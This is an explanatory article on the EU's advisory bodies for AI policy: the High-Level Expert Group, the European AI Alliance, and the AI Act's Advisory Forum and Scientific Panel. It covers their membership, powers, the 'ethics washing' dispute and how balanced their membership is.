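# The EU AI Act's Advisory Forum, Scientific Panel and earlier expert bodies as routes into EU AI policy

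## Who makes EU AI policy and how outsiders can advise

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law and now does much of the work of applying it. It also takes advice on AI from academics, engineers, campaigners and company staff who work outside government and keep their ordinary jobs. Four bodies are the main formal channels for this advice. The High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) worked from 2018 to 2020, alongside an open online forum called the European AI Alliance. The AI Act then provided for an Advisory Forum of stakeholders and a Scientific Panel of independent experts. The Commission appointed the members of both to two-year terms on 1 June 2026, according to *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*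 in The Brussels Times. None of the four can make rules, so their value to an outsider depends on whom they advise and when.

### Who proposes, adopts and enforces the rules

The Commission proposes EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, amend and adopt them. The AI Act went through this procedure again when the EU amended it in 2026 with a package known as the AI Omnibus. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the steps. The Commission submitted its proposal in 2025, and Parliament voted for its first amendments on 26 March 2026. On 13 May the Council committed by letter to approving the text it had negotiated with Parliament. Parliament adopted that text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June.

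A body that advises the Commission can influence this process before the Commission makes its proposal and after adoption, when the Commission writes guidelines and enforces the law. In between, Parliament and the Council negotiate the text, and anyone who wants to change it has to persuade members of Parliament or national governments. The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel had no real chance to shape the Omnibus, for example, because the Commission appointed them more than two weeks after the Council's letter.

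The AI Act sets duties according to risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as CV-sorting and credit scoring, and places light duties or none on most other systems. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. As of December 2026, the bans, the GPAI rules and the duty to mark AI-generated content apply, but the high-risk requirements do not. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final form of the Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

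The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the rules on GPAI models across the EU. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. The Omnibus moved supervision of some of these to the AI Office, namely systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model (with exceptions, such as AI for critical infrastructure) and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. When supervising these systems, the AI Office can demand information, enter and seal business premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office then has four months to announce whether it will.

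The AI Board, by contrast, is made up of representatives of every member state. The AI Office is its secretariat, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway attend as observers. The European Commission lists ten Board meetings between September 2024 and November 2026. The Board advises on guidelines and draft secondary rules and coordinates the national authorities, but it does not impose fines and decides little on its own. Its opinion has the most influence when the Commission assesses a code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission must then take "utmost account" of the Board's view. The Commission and the Board have so far confirmed two codes as adequate, one for GPAI models in August 2025 and one on AI-generated content in July 2026.

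The Board matters to outsiders because it, too, can ask the Advisory Forum for opinions. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that the chair of the Scientific Panel and a co-chair of the Advisory Forum briefed the national representatives on their work at the November meeting. The Board also endorsed new rules under which its members will elect a chair for a two-year term.

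The Omnibus did not change Article 67, on the Advisory Forum, or Article 68, on the Scientific Panel, but it did change two nearby provisions. A member state that calls on the Panel's experts may now have to pay them the same rate as the Commission does, and the AI Office is now entitled to "adequate resources" for enforcement, subject to the EU budget.

### What a Commission expert group is

The Commission had a system for getting outside advice long before it had an AI policy. The HLEG was a Commission expert group, which is an advisory body set up by the Commission or one of its departments and expected to meet more than once. The European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) govern all such groups and divide their members into five types.

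| Type | Who the member is | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | An individual in a personal capacity, who must act independently and in the public interest | A declaration of interests, which the Commission publishes |
| B | An individual who represents an interest that several stakeholders share | Entry in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists |
| C | An organisation: a company, association, NGO, trade union, university or law firm | Entry in the Transparency Register |
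| D | A national, regional or local authority of a member state | Only public employees may represent it |
| E | Another public body, such as an EU agency or an international organisation | Only public employees may represent it |

An academic can therefore join as a Type A member or attend on behalf of a university that is a Type C member. Only the Type A member has to be independent. If the Commission finds that a Type A applicant has a conflict of interest, it can reject the application, exclude the person from certain discussions, or appoint them as a Type B member, who openly represents an interest.

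The Commission normally selects Type A, B and C members through a public call, open for at least four weeks. It aims for expertise, geographical spread, a balance of interests and at least 40 per cent of each gender. Members normally work unpaid, but the Commission may reimburse travel and, in exceptional cases, pay Type A members up to €450 for a full day.

The Commission controls the agenda. A group acts at the request of a Commission department, or of its chair if the department agrees. The chair is usually a Commission official or someone the Commission has picked, though the Commission may let the members elect one. Officials can also choose which members to invite to a meeting. Groups try to reach consensus, but if they vote, members who lose can attach their reasons to the opinion.

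Expert groups advise the European Commission, but their advice is not binding. In October 2005 the Commission launched a public register that shows each group's mandate and members. It must publish agendas, minutes and members' submissions there or on a linked website, with exceptions for matters such as commercial interests and security.

These rules apply only in part to the two AI Act bodies. They cover "other similar entities", meaning advisory bodies set up by the EU legislature rather than the Commission, but only on points that the founding law leaves open. The Advisory Forum is clearly such an entity. *The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) notes that the Forum's terms of reference, members and meetings appear in the expert-group register. The publication duties therefore apply to it, but the AI Act takes precedence on several other points. Under Article 67 (European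 Union, 2024), the Forum elects two co-chairs, draws up its own rules of procedure, meets at least twice a year and must write an annual report.

The Scientific Panel has more rules of its own. It is governed by Article 68 and a dedicated implementing regulation, (EU) 2025/454, and the European Commission (2025) referred to both for the Panel's composition in its call for applicants. The regulation also covers the Panel's pay, so the unpaid default and €450 ceiling in the 2016 rules don't indicate what its members are paid. The 2016 rules probably fill any gaps in the Panel's own rules, since they cover bodies that advise on the implementation of EU law.

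The Commission prefers not to have advisory bodies like the Forum and the Panel created by legislation. In internal guidelines of October 2023, attached to its *Reply by the Commission on a request for information*, it told officials not to accept clauses in draft laws that create advisory groups, because setting up such groups should be its own prerogative. Being established by law gives the two bodies' members some security, since the Commission can close an ordinary expert group by itself but would need Parliament and the Council to abolish the Forum or the Panel.

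### What the Ombudsman found

The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, opened inquiries into expert groups in 2014 and 2024. The first ran until 2017 and covered a system of more than 800 groups. The Ombudsman held a public consultation, in which many contributors complained that corporate interests held too many seats, that the Commission classified members inconsistently, and that it had no effective conflict-of-interest policy for individual experts. The Ombudsman also studied the register of groups, sent the Commission detailed suggestions, and later inspected documents and met officials to see what had changed.

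Two of her proposals were formal recommendations, which she makes only when she has found maladministration. She wanted minutes to set out the positions members took and deliberations to be open by default. Minutes must now be "meaningful and complete", and a group may vote to meet in public if the Commission agrees, but the Commission did not make openness the default. The 2016 rules included most of her other suggestions, such as the public calls, the link with the Transparency Register and the published declarations of interest. She called the result "commendable".

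Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, was much less impressed than the Ombudsman. In *The Commission's new rules on Expert Groups* (2016), it acknowledged two positive changes but argued that big business would continue to dominate the groups. The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the Ombudsman was judging the rules, and her confidence that they would improve balance was a forecast. She also considered a group balanced if its members together supply the expertise its task needs, even if the numbers are unequal. Having many company representatives therefore does not by itself break the rules. She regretted that the Commission had not defined "balance". She considered funding to help poorer organisations take part largely a political question and left it to the politicians.

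The complaint about business access persists and extends beyond expert groups. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman suggests European Commission invite NGOs to meetings with pesticide industry* (2024) reported that an NGO network had objected that the Commission invited only industry to meetings on pesticides. The Ombudsman thought the Commission should invite all relevant stakeholders.

The 2024 inquiry examined whether the transparency rules work in practice. In its reply, the European Commission counted about 660 groups and 460 sub-groups. Since December 2017, they had held 178 meetings that the public could attend or watch online, or about one for every six bodies in more than six years. The Commission defended closed meetings, arguing that experts speak more freely in them.

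The Commission said in its reply that it has no general practice of reporting back to a group on how it used the group's input, and no internal guidance on doing so. It said that it "often" tells groups how it will take their views into account and that its documents often refer to their recommendations, but it gave no figures for either. Neither inquiry was designed to measure how many proposals an expert group had changed, so anyone who wants to know has to work it out from the documents, case by case.

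### Four tests of influence

Membership of an advisory body looks good on a CV even if nobody listens to the body's advice, so it helps to have tests that do not depend on prestige. Four useful tests are access, initiative, traceable change and cost.

Access depends on who hears the advice and whether they hear it before they decide. The officials who run a group, the head of the AI Office, the national governments on the AI Board and a commissioner are very different audiences. Agendas and attendance lists can show who was at a meeting, but not whether any of them could still be persuaded.

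Ordinary expert groups lack initiative, the power to start work without an invitation. They can still do good work, but only on questions the Commission has requested or approved. The Advisory Forum likewise prepares its opinions at the request of the Board or the Commission. The Scientific Panel can act without a request in one way, by sending the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a GPAI model.

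Traceable change is the hardest test to pass. The best evidence would be a draft from before the advice, the advice itself, and a later text or decision that adopts it, ideally with an official acknowledgement. A citation alone is weaker evidence. The Commission writes the mandate and picks the members, so it may cite advice it was already inclined to follow, and others may have asked for the same thing. Most meetings are closed, so some influence will leave no trace in public documents and could be missed.

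Members have to prepare for and attend meetings, travel, disclose their interests and keep information confidential, and any payment from the Commission offsets only part of this. Even at the 2016 ceiling, ten full days of work would bring in only €4,500. A large company can make an unpaid seat part of an employee's job, but a small NGO or an academic with a teaching load often cannot. This is one reason a formally open call can still produce an unbalanced group.

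### Other part-time ways in

Outsiders can also advise through several routes that require less commitment than a two-year appointment. Anyone can answer a public consultation on the Commission's Have Your Say website. The Commission generally publishes a factual summary within eight weeks and a fuller analysis of the responses later, so a consultation can leave a better public record than an expert group, though it offers far less contact with officials. Outside experts can also help write codes of practice. Independent experts developed the GPAI code, and about 190 organisations signed the one on AI-generated content before the legal duties began to apply, according to the European Commission. Such codes are voluntary and have limited legal effect, but companies do rely on them to show compliance. The Omnibus added a narrower route by allowing the AI Office to appoint external experts and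 auditors when it supervises the AI systems in its charge. The Commission also holds one-off forums. Its *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* invited senior AI developers, investors, industrial firms and other experts to apply by 12 March 2026 for a four-and-a-half-hour online meeting on 23 April, and it let any interested party send a written statement. The meeting was to follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it, and the AI Office undertook to publish the key insights. Such a meeting takes little of a participant's time, but the 2016 rules exempt one-off events, so nobody has to publish minutes that would show whose ideas the Commission took up.

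## The High-Level Expert Group on AI and the European AI Alliance

Of the four bodies, only the High-Level Expert Group has finished its work and advised on a subject that the EU has since legislated on. The AI Act cites the group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by name, and several of the Act's binding requirements derive from them. Some members nevertheless thought that the Commission had ignored them and that industry had weakened the guidelines. There is good evidence for both accounts, because the Commission made much more use of the group's documents than of its members.

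### How the Commission chose the group

The Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, accepted applications to the expert group from 9 March to 9 April 2018. The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* provided for up to 30 members, including both individuals and organisations. Applicants needed good English and proven experience in AI or a related field, including philosophy and the arts. Nearly 500 applied, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), and the Commission appointed 52 on 14 June. AlgorithmWatch, a German NGO that studies automated decision-making, won a seat as an organisation.

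Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented the European University Association in the group. In slides for a European Parliament seminar, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) gives the same figures. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted the industry's lobby associations together with the companies and got 26 members, half the group. They found only four ethics experts and no academic specialist in data protection. The software company SAP, they wrote, in effect had three representatives: its own AI expert, the lobby association DIGITALEUROPE, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

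The members' other ties are hard to check. A news report, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, found that the Commission had refused to release the experts' declarations because they contained personal data. This refusal is hard to reconcile with the 2016 rules on publishing Type A members' declarations. The report noted that Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, also receives money from technology companies.

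Like other expert groups, this one worked unpaid and at the request of its Commission department, DG CNECT. DG CNECT appointed one of the members as chair, on the members' recommendation, and could set up sub-groups and define their tasks. The call mentioned four to seven meetings a year, but *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) lists nine, totalling 13 days, in the less than nine months before the group adopted the Guidelines. Members also worked online. Nathalie Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission but wrote the article in her own name.

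### What the group produced

The group published a draft of the Guidelines on 18 December 2018, less than six months after its first meeting. More than 500 people and organisations commented during a six-week consultation, and national officials gave their views at a meeting in January. The final version came out on 8 April 2019. In it the group described trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these it derived seven requirements:

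- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
- accountability

A list of questions followed, to help AI developers and users check their own systems. All of it was voluntary, but on the day of publication the Commission endorsed the seven requirements in a Communication, a formal policy statement that needs the agreement of every commissioner's office. Smuha notes that the Commission rarely issues one for an expert group's report.

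The Policy and Investment Recommendations followed on 26 June 2019, with 33 proposals for the EU institutions and national governments. Many concerned funding, skills and competitiveness. The group also asked governments to consider binding rules on traceability, auditing and prior checks for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) highlighted the call to ban AI-based scoring of citizens, but complained that much of the rest recommended "further study".

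On the same day, the Commission opened a trial of the list of questions in the Guidelines, which ran until 1 December 2019. The trial combined two surveys, 50 day-long interviews with companies and a feedback page on the AI Alliance (Stix, 2021, *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*). More than 350 organisations took part. The group used their feedback to write the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment checklist that the Commission offers as a web tool and a PDF. The group presented ALTAI in July 2020 and ended its work that month with a report on how its recommendations would apply to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing.

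### Human oversight, from guideline to law

The requirement for human oversight appears at every stage from the 2018 draft to the AI Act. The group described three forms of it in the final Guidelines. A person may be able to intervene in every decision ("human-in-the-loop"), monitor the system as it runs ("human-on-the-loop"), or control its overall use, including whether to use it at all ("human-in-command"). The group wanted more testing and stricter governance where people can exercise less oversight.

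The European Commission then set out options for a law in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020. It proposed human oversight as one of a handful of requirements for high-risk AI. The passage on oversight opens with a sentence taken almost word for word from the Guidelines, including the awkward phrase "helps ensuring". The group's trial of the question list also gave the Commission a reason to legislate on human oversight. The White Paper reported that existing law already covered some of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

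The group's requirement for human oversight can be traced into the AI Act. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 included human oversight as Article 14. According to the proposal's explanatory memorandum, the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the group's Guidelines. In the final Act, Article 14 obliges companies to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Recital 73 explains the article, and recital 27 lists all seven of the group's requirements.

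The Act departs from the group's Guidelines in important ways. The Guidelines address all AI systems, whereas Article 14 covers only high-risk ones. In 2023 Parliament tried to apply a version of the group's principles to every system, but the principles ended up in recital 27, which is not binding. The Act also adds precise duties that the Guidelines lack. For example, two people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The Guidelines' requirement on societal and environmental wellbeing survives mainly in voluntary codes. Because of the Omnibus delay, Article 14 will first apply more than eight years after the Guidelines were published.

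The match could also have causes other than the group. EU data protection law already restricted decisions based solely on automated processing, and EU machinery law had long required emergency stops, which resemble the stop function in Article 14. The group started from a 2018 statement by the Commission's standing ethics advisers. It could also draw on *AI4People*, a 2018 synthesis of earlier principles whose lead author, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, was a member of the group. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted similar principles in May 2019, and several members of the group also sat on the OECD's expert group. The AI Act would therefore probably have required human oversight even if the group had never met. The group's clearer contribution was a list of requirements that companies had tried out and the Commission had endorsed, ready for use when the Commission's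 new president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised AI legislation in 2019.

In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, wrote that the Commission had prepared the White Paper without the group's direct input. They said it had not waited for the group's final results and had left members to learn of the paper from the press. They also objected to dividing sectors into high-risk and low-risk, because a system that looks harmless can drift into dangerous uses. The Act later dropped the White Paper's reliance on sectors but kept the separate high-risk category. The White Paper did not take up the two philosophers' proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics, which the group had included in its recommendations.

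### The "ethics washing" dispute

A year earlier, Metzinger had made the more serious charge that the Guidelines served as "ethics washing", which he defined as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, an abridged version of his April 2019 newspaper article, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject.

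His main evidence was how the group handled "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, to define them. They held workshops and drew up a list. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, as a leading opponent of the term. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the journalists. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she praised the result as "a breakthrough" for such a diverse group.

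The group kept the four examples that Metzinger gave, but as "critical concerns". The AI Act later treated them very differently from one another.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Not covered, because the Act exempts military AI |
| Scoring of citizens | Banned where it leads to unjustified or unrelated harm to people |
| Automatic identification by facial recognition | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions; most other remote identification is high-risk |
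| AI systems that operate in disguise | Allowed, but people must generally be told that they are dealing with AI |

The EU adopted only some of Metzinger's red lines, and no one can show that his list caused them. The group had also asked for a ban on scoring in its recommendations, and campaigners and members of Parliament wanted bans too. A leaked draft of the White Paper contained a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces, but in the published version the Commission proposed only a debate. Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital policy at University College London, told MIT Technology Review that the Commission often takes more extreme positions in early drafts as a tactic. A softer final text is therefore weak evidence that lobbying succeeded.

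Smuha rejected the charge of ethics washing. She argued that critics who wanted law should not have blamed the group, because the Commission had asked it for non-binding guidelines. The group recommended binding rules two months after the guidelines. After the consultation, a small legal team had gone through the draft to separate legal duties from ethical ones. The group had to decide by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Any member, including Metzinger, could have refused to sign and written a dissent, but none did.

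Her point about the mandate is sound, and the later passage of the AI Act counters the claim that ethics would replace law. Her point about consensus is weaker. A consensus rule stops a faction from adding text that others reject, but it also makes it easier to keep text out, and Metzinger was complaining about a deletion. The final Guidelines partly support his case. They treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and they advise against proceeding with a system if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The group thus kept the idea of a limit but did not agree on which uses to rule out.

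The group also removed a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become intelligent enough to escape human control. According to Klöver and Fanta, the objections came from Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum rather than from industry, and the two threatened to leave if the section stayed. Smuha recalls that members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting, and that they often did not divide into industry and everyone else. Only a footnote remained. The AI Act's recital on systemic risk mentions problems of control over general-purpose models, so the law went further on this subject than the group did.

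Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, criticised the group's second document for its framing, the range of people and expertise behind it, and its neglect of who holds power over data and computing infrastructure. Unlike Metzinger, who objected to words that the group deleted, Veale was concerned with questions that it hardly raised. Such gaps are harder to repair later. The AI Act mostly regulates AI systems as products, and the EU dealt with the power of large platforms in separate laws.

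Access Now, although a member, also thought the recommendations fell short on human rights. Charlotte Stix, who coordinated the group after Smuha, accepted that the balance between industry and civil society could have been better. She suggested that the Commission hand-pick under-represented organisations outside the public call. But she also concluded that the Guidelines had "a significant policy impact", because their seven requirements formed the basis of the duties proposed in the White Paper. Both coordinators had an interest in the group's reputation, but the texts support Stix on this point.

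### The European AI Alliance

The European AI Alliance opened on 14 June 2018, the day the Commission appointed the expert group. Anyone could register, and members could post on a forum, write blogs, share documents and question the experts, who acted as the Alliance's steering group. The Alliance had more than 3,500 members by August 2019, according to Smuha, and Stix later put the number at over 4,000. It held its first assembly on 26 June 2019, when the expert group presented its recommendations, and further assemblies in 2020, 2021 and 2023.

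The Alliance had its clearest effect through the consultation on the draft Guidelines, which the Commission ran on the Alliance's platform but also opened to non-members. The group published a summary of the comments and its response to them with the final text. Several changes followed points on which many commenters agreed. The group added a section on trade-offs between principles, paid more attention to context, and replaced the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" with a framework for all AI used there. Commenters were as divided as the group on artificial general intelligence and on how positive the tone should be, so they gave it no clear direction.

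The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who was not a member of the group, took an informal route. He commented publicly on the draft and helped Metzinger prepare passages for the Guidelines. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, reports that none of this work made it into the final version.

All of the documented changes came from comments that people submitted on a specific draft, through an online form and by a deadline. No published study appears to trace a change in EU policy to the Alliance's ordinary forum posts. Stix recommends this kind of open engagement as a model but did not measure its effect.

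The Alliance continued for five years after the expert group ended. In its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, the Commission announced that it would turn the Alliance into the Apply AI Alliance, a forum for AI suppliers, industry, academics, public bodies and civil society. The new forum mainly aims to get European companies and public services to use AI, so answering a consultation is usually a better way to comment on how the Commission enforces the AI Act.

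## The Advisory Forum's members, powers and first months

The Advisory Forum advises on how to apply the AI Act, which did not yet exist when the High-Level Expert Group gave its advice. The Forum is also much larger. The Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applications, accepting just under one applicant in four, compared with about one in ten for the expert group. Members are unpaid and can give formal opinions only when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. The Forum met twice in 2026, and as of early December there is no public sign that it has issued an opinion.

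### What Article 67 allows

The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 67* page requires the Commission to appoint members from among stakeholders with "recognised expertise in the field of AI". The Commission must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and larger companies.

Five bodies have permanent seats. Two are EU agencies, the Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) and the cybersecurity agency ENISA. The other three, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write European technical standards. FRA (2026) counts the 174 appointed members separately from these five, which makes 179 in all. The AI Office can also invite observers, and so far the only one is Canada's National Research Council.

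The appointed members serve for two years. Under the article, this term "may be extended by up to no more than four years", which could mean four years in total or four more. The European Commission treats the term as renewable once, for a maximum of four years.

The most important limit, in paragraph 8, is that the Forum gives written advice when the Board or the Commission asks for it, and nothing in the article lets it send an opinion unasked. The AI Board has more freedom. Its earlier rules of procedure, published by the European Commission, allowed it to issue opinions on its own initiative. The Scientific Panel can at least send alerts about general-purpose AI models.

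The Forum controls some of its own work. It can set up standing or temporary sub-groups to examine specific questions, and the article doesn't require a request first. It can also invite outside experts to its meetings. It must publish an annual report on its activities, which could include a sub-group's findings even if the Commission never asked for an opinion on the subject. The Forum has not yet tested the limits of these powers.

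Articles 40 and 41 of the AI Act give the Forum a firmer role in technical standards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must consult the Forum, among other stakeholders, when it prepares the formal request that starts the standards bodies' work, or when it drafts common specifications. These are technical rules the Commission can write itself if suitable standards do not arrive. The law presumes that a company following a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers, so many companies will look to the standards before the Act itself.

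The Commission must therefore include the Forum in this work, though it can ignore the Forum's advice. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are in an odd position because, as permanent members, they can advise on requests that the Commission will then send them. For an outsider who cares about how developers test or document high-risk systems, the chance to influence standards is probably the best reason to want a seat.

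### Who could apply in 2025

The Commission's call for expressions of interest ran from 17 July to 14 September 2025. That was more than twice the four-week minimum for ordinary expert groups, though most of it fell in the summer holidays. Applicants needed AI-related expertise and a strong track record, according to MLex's *EU seeks AI experts for an advisory forum* (2025). The Commission also aimed for gender and geographical balance and a mix of specialists in areas including AI literacy, GPAI and the sectors the Act covers, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

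The seats appear to belong to organisations, each of which sends a named person. ECTP's *Call for applications to join the Advisory Forum under the AI Act* (2025), a notice from a construction research network, said the call was open to "experts from organisations" with a record in AI. The think tank Open Future (2026) announced Zuzanna Warso as its "representative" to the Forum. But ALLAI (2026), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, reported that the Commission had selected its president, Catelijne Muller, who had also sat on the High-Level Expert Group.

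This matters most to academics, because a professor would normally need a university or research institute to nominate them, and would represent it in the Forum. Someone who changes jobs during the term would probably lose the seat. The organisation probably also has to be in the Transparency Register, as organisations in ordinary expert groups do.

According to ECTP's notice, the Commission would not pay members but expected them to take an active part in meetings, sub-groups and written work. Members should spend little on travel to Brussels, since the first meeting was online and the second was hybrid. The main expense is staff time, especially for a small organisation that joins a sub-group.

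The odds of one in four are an average over very different applicants. The Commission has announced the total number of applicants but not the number from each category or country, so an NGO or a university may have had a much better or worse chance than a large company. An applicant's country may also have mattered a good deal. The journalist Brejlová reported in *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* that Lukáš Benzl, the head of the Czech AI association, would be the only member from the Czech Republic. An even split would give each EU country six or seven seats, although many members are international companies or EU-wide associations that don't represent one country.

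Brejlová also named some of the companies in the Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face, along with IBM, Qualcomm, Bosch and Philips. The trade associations include the German industry federation BDI, the carmakers' association ACEA and DIGITALEUROPE, which also sat on the High-Level Expert Group.

Several of these companies develop the GPAI models that the AI Office supervises. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies therefore advise the Commission on applying the Act while it examines their conduct. Article 67 allows this because it calls for a balance of interests and does not require members to be independent. The Forum takes no part in deciding individual enforcement cases.

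### The delay

Applicants waited eight and a half months after the call closed. On 29 April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office. The signatories included Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC, disability and anti-racism groups, and legal scholars such as Lilian Edwards. Their letter, published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026), said they had asked the AI Office several times for a timeline and had not received enough information.

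The signatories argued that the delay did not affect everyone equally. Without the Forum, they wrote, the AI Office and the AI Board discussed matters such as prohibited uses and high-risk classification mainly with each other. To contribute, outsiders needed contacts in Brussels and knowledge of how the institutions work, and large companies are more likely to have these than groups representing people harmed by AI. The signatories welcomed the AI Office's occasional consultations but said a permanent body would be more predictable. They added that organisations with uncertain funding cannot easily keep staff free for work that may start at any time.

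The Commission appointed the members 33 days after the letter. The letter may have sped up the appointments, though nobody has published evidence that it did. Officials had more than 700 applications to assess and had probably done most of that work before the letter arrived.

ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), an explainer from July, lists what went ahead in the meantime without structured advice from stakeholders: guidelines on prohibited practices, guidelines on high-risk systems, and the AI Omnibus. The Omnibus is the strongest example, because Parliament and the Council had agreed its text before the Commission appointed the Forum. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complained in *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) that the Commission had instead discussed the Omnibus in "Reality Checks" with a small group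 of mostly industry representatives. EDRi had signed the letter and is not neutral. Still, it would have been harder to fill a body mainly with companies if the law required its membership to be balanced.

The high-risk guidelines are a weaker example. They were a draft when the Forum first met in June, and the Commission asked its members for initial feedback on them. The Forum missed the early drafting, when the approach is usually easiest to change, but it could still comment before the final version.

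### Is the Forum balanced?

ECNL counted 36 organisations registered as non-profit among the 174 members, or 21 per cent. From this it concluded that only a fifth of the seats go to groups working for rights and the public interest, and suggested that the Forum falls short of the balance the Act requires. The count is useful, but "registered as non-profit" and "non-commercial" are different categories.

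Many trade associations, including DIGITALEUROPE, are legally non-profit but exist to promote the interests of companies. ECNL does not say whether its 36 include any such associations. If they do, public-interest groups hold less than a fifth of the seats.

Article 67 lists academia alongside industry, start-ups, SMEs and civil society, and a university would normally count as a non-commercial member. But many European universities and some research institutes are public bodies, which a count of non-profit organisations may leave out. The non-commercial share of the Forum is therefore probably higher than 21 per cent. Non-commercial members would hold half of the 174 seats only if there were at least 51 beyond ECNL's 36, and more if any of the 36 are trade associations.

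Article 67 does not require an equal split of seats or any other fixed proportion. The European Ombudsman accepted unequal numbers in ordinary expert groups if the members together had the right expertise, but that reasoning applies less strongly here because the Act specifically requires a balance of interests. Giving companies and their associations three-quarters of the Forum's seats would be hard to defend under that wording, though giving them just over half probably would not be.

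ECNL's figure shows that civil society is a clear minority. That is a fair political complaint, but it does not show that the Commission broke the law. The Commission has not shown that it met the requirement either. Its announcements list the kinds of members it chose but not how many of each, and give no figures for the second balance, between SMEs and larger companies. It could answer much of the criticism by publishing its own classification of the members.

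How much the numbers matter depends on how the Forum takes decisions. If it votes by simple majority, 36 organisations can lose every vote. If it works by consensus, they can block text they dislike, but so can the companies. In the High-Level Expert Group, a consensus rule helped industry members remove the term "red lines". ECNL sent the Commission recommendations on behalf of human rights organisations and public-interest researchers, asking for Forum rules that would give civil society a strong voice.

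### The first two meetings

The Forum first met on 19 June 2026. Members discussed working arrangements and priorities, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026). The Commission presented its draft code of practice on AI-generated content and asked for first reactions on standards and the high-risk guidelines. Members had little time to affect the code, since the Commission and the AI Board confirmed it as adequate the following month. They had more time for the guidelines, but so did other stakeholders, because a consultation was open until 23 July.

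At the second meeting, on 16 November, the members elected two co-chairs. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, one represents the Forum's non-commercial views and the other its commercial views. The non-commercial co-chair is Laura Lázaro Cabrera, deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) Europe, where she works on fundamental rights in EU technology law. CDT Europe co-signed the April letter. The commercial co-chair is Catarina Santos Nunes, chief operating officer and chief compliance officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI-based predictive analytics. Non-commercial members thus hold half of the leadership, whatever their share of the seats, and the commercial post did not go to a large AI developer.

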